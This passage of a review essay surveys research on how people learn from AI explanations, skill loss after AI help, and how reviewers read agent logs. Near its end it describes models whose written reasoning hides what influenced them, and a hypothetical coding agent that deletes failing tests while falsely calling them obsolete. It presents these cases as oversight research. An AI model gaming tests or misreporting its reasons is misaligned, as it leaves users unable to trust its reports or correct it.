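People who chose before seeing the contrast felt less competent and less free to make their own decisions than those who saw the predicted wrong choice beforehand, but the two groups did not differ significantly in learning. Among everyone who had AI help, feeling competent was almost unrelated to learning (r = 0.01).

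*Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025) also supports direct explanation. In its experiment, 458 people tried to predict the next symbol in a fixed sequence with some random noise. They received AI advice, advice with explanations, or no help, and the researchers removed the advice after 40 of the 80 trials. People given explanations learned faster than both other groups and recovered better once the advice was gone, but the benefit was much smaller for harder sequences. This task is closer to learning about an agent than the meal or exercise tasks are, because people had to find a hidden pattern they couldn't work out from general knowledge. However, a fixed sequence doesn't respond to its surroundings as a delivery robot does.

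The evidence from feedback with explanations is weaker. Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, showed 573 people Google Street View pictures and asked whether each was taken in Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each answer, people saw which city the AI would have chosen. About half also saw the parts of the picture that had most influenced the AI, such as Hamburg's red brick buildings. Nobody was told the correct city, even when the AI was wrong.

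People who had never visited Germany or Israel found the feedback more informative when it came with these highlights, and so felt they had learned more. However, their ratings of their own learning had almost no relation to their scores (a correlation of about 0.06). Judging from the correlations that Förster and colleagues report, people with highlights got only about a quarter of a picture more right out of ten, which could easily be chance. The experiment suggests that novices like explained feedback, but the AI gave feedback in all ten scored rounds, so there is little evidence about how well they would do without it.

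### Performance after a chatbot is taken away

The experiments described so far compared different kinds of explanation. Newer studies test whether practising a task with a capable AI assistant leaves people worse at it than practising without one.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments in which some people could ask OpenAI's GPT-5 for help. The researchers gave the model each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and receive it. They then removed the model without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

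| Experiment | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. As a result, the researchers excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The improved version instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone first took without AI. The effect on solving problems shrank from d = −0.45 to d = −0.20 but was still significant (p = 0.019).

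The evidence that AI makes people give up is less consistent than the paper's title implies. In the improved fractions experiment, the largest of the three, the difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.24). It was significant in the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. That seems fair, since nobody could have read the text so quickly.

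*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect in an experiment with logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the 124 participants put six objects in order by following five rules. They worked alone, then had 20 minutes in which some of them could ask a simulated AI for help, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object, without a reason. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request.

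From the first phase to the last, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people who had no AI, 1.66 for people who had expensive help and 1.32 for people who had cheap help. This order is consistent with easy help reducing practice, but the gap between cheap help and no AI is uncertain. The paper reports p < 0.10 on a one-tailed test, which would be about 0.2 on a two-tailed test. In the last phase, people who had had cheap help placed objects as accurately as the others but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who had had no AI.

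Studies of AI coding assistants are more directly relevant to people who supervise agents. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with programmers who were learning an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). According to Trattner's summary, the programmers who could use AI mastered less of the library. Wu and colleagues add that AI help can weaken people's grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, all of which they need to check a coding agent's work. However, Liu and colleagues count the experiment among those with small samples, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

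Such losses are not inevitable. Trattner also describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) on a task with a series of changing decisions. People did better while they had AI help, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit after the help ended.

### Asking for answers and working with the AI

People who have the same assistant can use it very differently. After the improved fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people in the AI group how they had used the assistant.

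| Use of the AI | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available (control group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, and those who chose differently may have differed to begin with, so the results don't establish that asking for answers harms people or that asking for hints protects them. The researchers point out that all the groups did about equally well on an initial test of three easy problems.

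This test missed some differences between the people in each group. People who ignored the AI had almost the same experience as the control group, since neither got any help from it. Yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, even though the two groups had started within about two points of each other. Most of that gap probably reflects the kind of person who ignores free answers, so similar differences could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. People who asked for hints also did no better than the control group, so at best, asking for hints avoided the harm of having an AI without teaching them anything extra.

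Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. They had 139 people play Connect Four and 111 play Othello, two board games in which a computer can calculate the best move. People solved one position with a chat assistant, then one or two similar positions alone. The assistant had access to the best next move and would give it to anyone who asked.

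People who explained their own thinking to the assistant tended to play better later (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked directly for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). Later play also tended to be better when the assistant had explained the position and worse when it had named the next move. These correlations can't show what caused what, because someone who already understands the game has more thoughts to share, and someone who shares them is more likely to receive an explanation.

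Wu and colleagues measured how often people asked for help separately from how long they worked alone first. Suppose two people each spend 100 seconds on a puzzle and ask for help once, one after five seconds and the other after 80. The first worked alone for 5% of the time and the second for 80%. In the researchers' statistical model, people who worked alone for a larger share of the time improved more, and the number of requests made no difference once the model accounted for that share. Here too, people decided when to ask, and the researchers randomly assigned only the price of help.

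Shen and Tamkin's observations also suggest that programmers who stayed mentally engaged while using the AI kept more of what they would otherwise have learned. As with the other groups, nobody assigned them to work that way.

Stronger evidence comes from a randomized experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which gave some high-school students an unrestricted chatbot for practising mathematics and others a version that offered hints instead of answers. Trattner (2026) reports in *Verification Learning Theory* that students with the unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who had practised without one, while those with the hint version largely avoided this deficit. Because of the randomization, students' preferences can't explain the result. It supports the idea that ready answers displace useful practice, but it doesn't show that students learn more with AI hints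 than by practising without AI.

### A theory of checking and retention

Trattner's theory tries to explain why people who get the same answers from an AI may remember different amounts. It covers people who judge whether evidence supports a claim while seeing an AI's verdict, then read a correct explanation from another source. In one of the paper's examples, a sports drink improved trained athletes' performance in a trial, and the claim is that it would also help adults who rarely exercise. The AI correctly says that the evidence is insufficient. A person can copy this verdict or check whether the trial included the kind of people the claim is about.

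The theory assumes that people check less when they think the AI is more reliable. It calculates their belief about its reliability as follows:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is how reliable people have heard the AI is, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, and m is the number of those that were right. κ is the weight they give to what they heard, measured in verdicts. Suppose κ is 10 and someone hears that the AI is right 80% of the time. After ten correct verdicts, her estimate rises to (10 × 0.8 + 10) / 20, or 90%. Someone who hears that the AI is always right and sees the same ten verdicts stays at 100% and has less reason to check.

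Each check then adds one unit to the strength of the person's memory for the rule, whether or not the check succeeds. Reading the explanation without checking adds only a small fraction of a unit, ε. In an invented example with 20 claims, one person checks ten of them and another checks two. If ε is 0.1, the first gains 10 + 10 × 0.1 = 11 units, and the second gains 2 + 18 × 0.1 = 3.8. If ε is 0.6, they gain 16 and 12.8, and checking gives a much smaller advantage. (Both would then forget some of what they had learned.)

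ε thus puts a number on a question that also matters for AI agents, namely how much people learn from reading an explanation without first trying to work anything out. The theory assumes that it is well below 1, and Trattner acknowledges that this is least plausible for beginners, who learn well from worked examples.

The theory predicts that telling people an AI sometimes errs will improve their judgment months later, even if they never see it make a mistake. It also predicts that this advantage will disappear if the task already forces everyone to check, for example by asking which change in the evidence would alter the verdict, because people can't answer that by copying. Experiments could test both predictions.

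So far, Trattner has only simulated the theory, and he says that the simulations don't validate it. They show what would follow if its assumptions were true. The paper has not been peer reviewed. It assumes that every check teaches the same amount, whatever prompted it. This is a bold assumption, because someone who doubts the AI may both check more often and think harder each time.

### Applying the results to an agent's behavior

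People learn less when they can use an answer without thinking about the reason for it. This finding is the most likely to carry over to learning how an agent behaves, since it appeared in studies of both meals and school mathematics and doesn't depend on the subject. A delivery robot that says "I'm taking the canal path because the pavement is crowded" gives a customer both the answer and the reason. A trainee who is told only that the robot avoids crowded pavements, and then has to predict which way it will turn, must use the reason to reach the answer.

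The poor result for explanations shown after a first choice is less likely to apply to retrospective review. In the meal experiment, people saw what the AI recommended but didn't find out whether their own choice was right. Someone who predicts the robot's turn and then watches the recording does find out, because the correct answer is whatever the robot did. This is more like getting feedback with an explanation, which people learned from in all three of Gajos and Mamykina's experiments.

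Explaining an agent's action after people have predicted and seen it doesn't always help them learn, however. Anderson and colleagues' participants followed this sequence and didn't get better at predicting. The fact that avocados contain fat helps with every question about avocados, whereas a chart of the rewards an agent expects from one decision may not help with the next. The benefit is most likely to carry over when an explanation gives a rule the agent follows in many situations.

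Learning the task does not seem to teach people when the AI will fail. In the exercise experiment, people followed the AI's wrong recommendations 54% to 59% of the time with every kind of explanation, even though some groups learned more about exercise than others. This was a hard test for the contrastive explanations, because the alternative they offered in these cases was also wrong. The AI made no mistakes in the meal experiments, so people could not have learned to spot its mistakes there.

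The harm found in the chatbot experiments applies to explanations only where they replace practice that people would otherwise have had. A remote operator who used to judge each turn from the camera picture may lose some of that skill if a message always tells her what the robot is about to do. The customer loses no such practice, because she would never have tried to predict the robot. Reviewers who are used to explanations might give up sooner on an unexplained log, but experiments on solving fractions can't show whether they do.

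Finally, an agent's policy can change with an update, unlike facts about food or the rules of arithmetic. Someone who remembers that the robot turns away from crowds will predict its behavior wrongly if the new version waits for crowds to pass. Tests of what people retain about an agent therefore also need to measure whether they notice when it has changed.

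## Observation of people using and reviewing AI agents

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, and the researchers chose what people would see. People who work with an agent every day learn about it over weeks, from whatever it does. People who give a language-model agent a long task and come back later may have only its log to learn from. Studies of these people are more realistic than the experiments, but few test what the participants have understood.

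### Six weeks with an office display

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed eight office workers for six weeks as they used a system that estimated whether their managers were free to talk. The system had learned from the managers' own hourly reports and used signals such as typing and the sound of conversation. A screen outside each manager's door showed the estimate as a color between red (busy) and green (free). About half of the workers also saw a simple direct explanation, which showed up to three signals that had contributed most to the current estimate. The researchers interviewed each worker once before installing the screens and four times afterwards, about a week apart, and asked how they thought the system worked.

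The workers' lists of signals became more accurate mainly because they removed wrong guesses. They listed significantly fewer signals as the study went on, while the average number of correct ones hardly changed (2.1 in the first week and 2.0 in the last).

They didn't always have good grounds for removing them. One person ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother". The conclusion was correct, but the reason had nothing to do with how the system behaved. Another noticed that the display hadn't changed after she talked in her manager's office, and concluded that the system ignored sound, but sound was important to the estimates for all four managers.

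People's ideas about how the system turned these signals into an estimate fell into four types.

| How the worker thought the system chose a color | People |
|---|---|
| It compares the manager's current activity with a typical level | 3 |
| It recognizes the current activity and looks up how important it is | 2 |
| It works through a list of yes-or-no rules | 2 |
| The manager sets the color by hand | 1 |

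The first idea was closest to the truth. Each person kept basically the same idea from one interview to the next, even when it was wrong. The person who thought the manager set the color also saw the explanations, but took the listed signals to be the manager's justification for her choice. If the screen was red when the manager was free, this person assumed she had finished her work and not yet pressed the key, so nothing on the screen could have contradicted the belief that she set the color.

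The explanations seem to have done little. Two of the three people with the most accurate idea of how the system worked had seen only the colors. Apart from sound, people's answers left out nearly every signal they had learned from the display the week before. With about four people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The explanations also listed signals without showing how the system combined them, so they gave people little reason to rethink the process. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) describe the study as mostly visualization rather than explanation.

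The interviews were a mild form of retrospective review, because interviewers asked people to relate their theories to what they had seen. People's basic ideas still didn't change, but nobody told them whether their theories were right, so they were in much the same position as the unaided learners in research on discovery.

This system only displayed a color, and the researchers stopped it from learning during the study. Studies that follow people's mental models of today's agents for this long seem to be rare, and they would be harder to run. Sanchez and colleagues point out that newer systems adapt and increasingly act for their users across files, applications and the web, which may make mental models harder to form and to measure.

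### The record a reviewer has to read

Even a short recording can be hard to review. Penney and colleagues had 20 students watch a 16-minute replay of StarCraft II in pairs and try to understand one of the players. The students believed this player was an AI, but it was a human professional. Of the 202 questions they asked aloud, 148 were about what was happening and only 21 were about why the player had or hadn't done something. They also missed events that were important to them. Although the study shows how people search a recording rather than what they learn about an AI, it suggests why the questions in AAR/AI are useful, since people who are busy keeping up with events may not get as far as the reasons.

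A language-model agent can leave a much longer record. The model writes its reasoning, makes a tool call (such as opening a file or running a program), reads the result and decides what to do next, often repeating this many times. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and sometimes to more than 100 actions. A typical session had about four instructions, which makes roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words.

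Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A reviewer could therefore learn most about the agent from choices that the user didn't make and may not have noticed.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who give agents jobs that last from minutes to many hours. All of them had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another found that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. Such expertise helps a reviewer catch a mistake after it has happened, but not predict when the agent is likely to make another.

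### Finding facts in one run

New interfaces make these records easier to search. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested one that separates an agent's reasoning from its tool calls, shows how long each part of the job took, and lets people open the files it produced. Eight people used AgentGUI to answer 14 or 15 questions about one run, and an existing dashboard to answer as many about a run of a different job.

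| | AgentGUI | Existing dashboard | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% | 0.031 |
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds | 0.023 |

Zhao and colleagues note that a low score of 50% with the dashboard affected the difference in accuracy. If that was one person's score, the other seven averaged about 84%. The quiz covered things like what the agent had done, how long it had taken and what files it had produced, and it included guidance on where to look. This is a sensible way to test a search tool, but people could answer well without forming any general idea of how the agent behaves.

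The Atlas study used longer runs but did not test accuracy. Fourteen researchers each proposed two research questions, and an agent investigated each question for 84 minutes on average. A run left about 170 items to review, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace, with 20 minutes for each. Both workspaces included the full transcript and a chat window for questions, much like After-Action Explanation. Atlas added a tree of the directions the agent had pursued, postponed or ruled out, and several ways to arrange its output.

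People rated the agent's decisions as more transparent with Atlas (a median of 6.0 against 3.8, p = 0.0002) and found the work less demanding (8.8 against 12.0 out of 20). The ordinary workspace contained the same information, so the difference came from how Atlas arranged it. But these are self-ratings, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show whether people checked the agent's work more accurately. In Lee's experiment, the group that rated its understanding highest made the worst predictions.

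Some of what people learned from Atlas was more about their own subject than about the agent. Eight of them treated the directions the agent had dropped as ideas for their next experiments. In a follow-up, six people used Atlas for about a week, and one described learning from how the agent found and applied a suitable framework.

Knowing what an agent did in one run is often not enough to predict what it will do in the next. A reviewer who reads that the agent used 20 samples can answer a question about the sample size, but she may not know whether the agent always uses small samples, does so only when time is short, or copied the number from an example. Each possibility leads to a different prediction about the next job, and she can rarely tell from one run which is right.

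Zhao and colleagues' agent did each job twice, so they already have most of what they would need for a prediction test. They could ask people to study one run and predict what the agent did in the other, then compare those predictions with those of people who had seen neither run. Even an excellent reviewer would get some predictions wrong, because a language-model agent can do the same job in different ways.

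An agent can produce better results without anyone understanding it. AgentGUI includes an automatic manager, a language model that checks the agent's work and sends it back with comments. In an experiment without human reviewers, one such check raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%.

### Approving, interrupting and watching

Live review of a language-model agent can mean approving each action, watching the work and interrupting it, or agreeing on a plan at the start. Suh and colleagues describe two tools for this. Cocoa lets a person and an agent write a plan and carry it out together, and Magentic-UI includes guards on the agent's actions.

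Approving a plan might encourage people to think about what the agent will do, but it is unclear whether this improves their predictions. A plan also leaves many choices open. One engineer in the Atlas interviews confirmed that an agent had followed the plan, and later found a mistake in the code that had affected the result.

There is much more evidence about what users do than about what they learn. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. A turn here is the agent's work from when it starts until it next stops.

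| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have better instincts about when to step in, but acknowledges that they may simply be attempting harder tasks. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preference.

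The experienced users may have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent that heavily may have been more willing than most to let it work alone.

Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People would probably intervene less with a more capable agent even if they had learned nothing about it.

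### What usage logs can't show

A log can show how often people interrupt an agent, but people with very different levels of understanding can interrupt at the same rate. In an invented example, an agent goes wrong in ten of 100 turns, and two users each interrupt nine turns.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted turns in which the agent was going wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Interrupted turns in which it was doing well | 1 | 8 |
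| Turns in which the user missed an error | 2 | 9 |

Both users have an interruption rate of 9%, but the second shows no sign of knowing when the agent will fail, because someone who interrupted nine turns at random would also catch about one of the ten errors.

Users' reasons for interrupting also vary. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A user can notice that an agent is slow without being able to predict what it will do next.

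The company's report on expertise has a similar limit. Claude rated how well users seemed to know their task and judged whether each session had succeeded. By the strictest standard, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of sessions with novices succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. One example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python, a programming language, but knows exactly which rules a script has to enforce and notices the case it gets wrong. Despite knowing accounting well, this person might be no better than a novice at predicting what the agent will do.

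The two ratings aren't fully independent, either. Claude made both from the same transcripts, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make its user look less expert.

To find out whether experience improves understanding, researchers would have to question users directly, because logs don't record what users expect an agent to do. They could pause the agent at random moments and ask the user what it will do next and whether that will work. Comparing the accuracy of the same people's answers in their tenth and hundredth sessions, with the same version of the agent, would show whether they had learned to predict it.

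### When the agent's reasons don't match its actions

The record of a language-model agent's actions usually includes reasons that the model wrote itself. These may not reflect why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its action.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to questions and looked for cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, its reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. The models were answering questions rather than carrying out long jobs, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a reviewer can't assume that a clear reason that fits the action is the real one.

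People can form a false mental model of an agent when the reason it gives for a decision isn't the real one. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test (a small program that checks whether other code works) and writes that the test was obsolete. The user concludes that the agent deletes obsolete tests, when it actually deletes any test it can't get the code to pass.

| The test | What the stated reason leads the user to expect | What the agent does |
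|---|---|---|
| Obsolete, and the code fails it | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| Obsolete, but the code passes it | Deletes it | Keeps it |
| Still needed, but the code fails it | Keeps it | Deletes it |
| Still needed, and the code passes it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The user's expectation is right in the first and last cases. If those are the ones she usually sees, she will become more confident in a false explanation. The third case matters most, because the agent removes a test that has found a real fault. Rereading the agent's reason won't reveal the problem, but comparing its decisions about several tests could. Retrospective review of these agents therefore lets people check the reasons against the actions, an advantage that doesn't depend on how people learn. They may not bother if the reason already seems sufficient, which is the danger of the illusion of explanatory depth.

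One person in the Atlas follow-up did catch a misleading chat summary, which suggested that an experiment had run successfully when the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data. The tree could contradict the summary because the mistake was about what had happened. A false reason is harder to catch, because the record may contain no separate evidence of why the agent acted. The tree also gives reasons for the directions the agent ruled out, but the study didn't test whether those were the real ones.

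Asking the agent more questions may not solve the problem. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should work out what a user already understands and teach them about itself over a long conversation, as a tutor would. This might have helped the worker who thought the manager was setting the color, because the model could have addressed that belief directly. But the approach depends on a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues accept that it could miss important behavior in a deceptive one. Where the stakes are high, they think methods that examine a model's internal workings may be more suitable.

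They also suggest that researchers combine the two by changing something inside the model while questioning it and checking whether its explanations fit the effects. They offer no experiment to support this, and few users could do it. But a user can often change the task instead. Someone who doubts that the agent deletes only obsolete tests could give it a copy of the project with a test that is clearly still needed but that the code can't pass, and see whether the agent deletes it.
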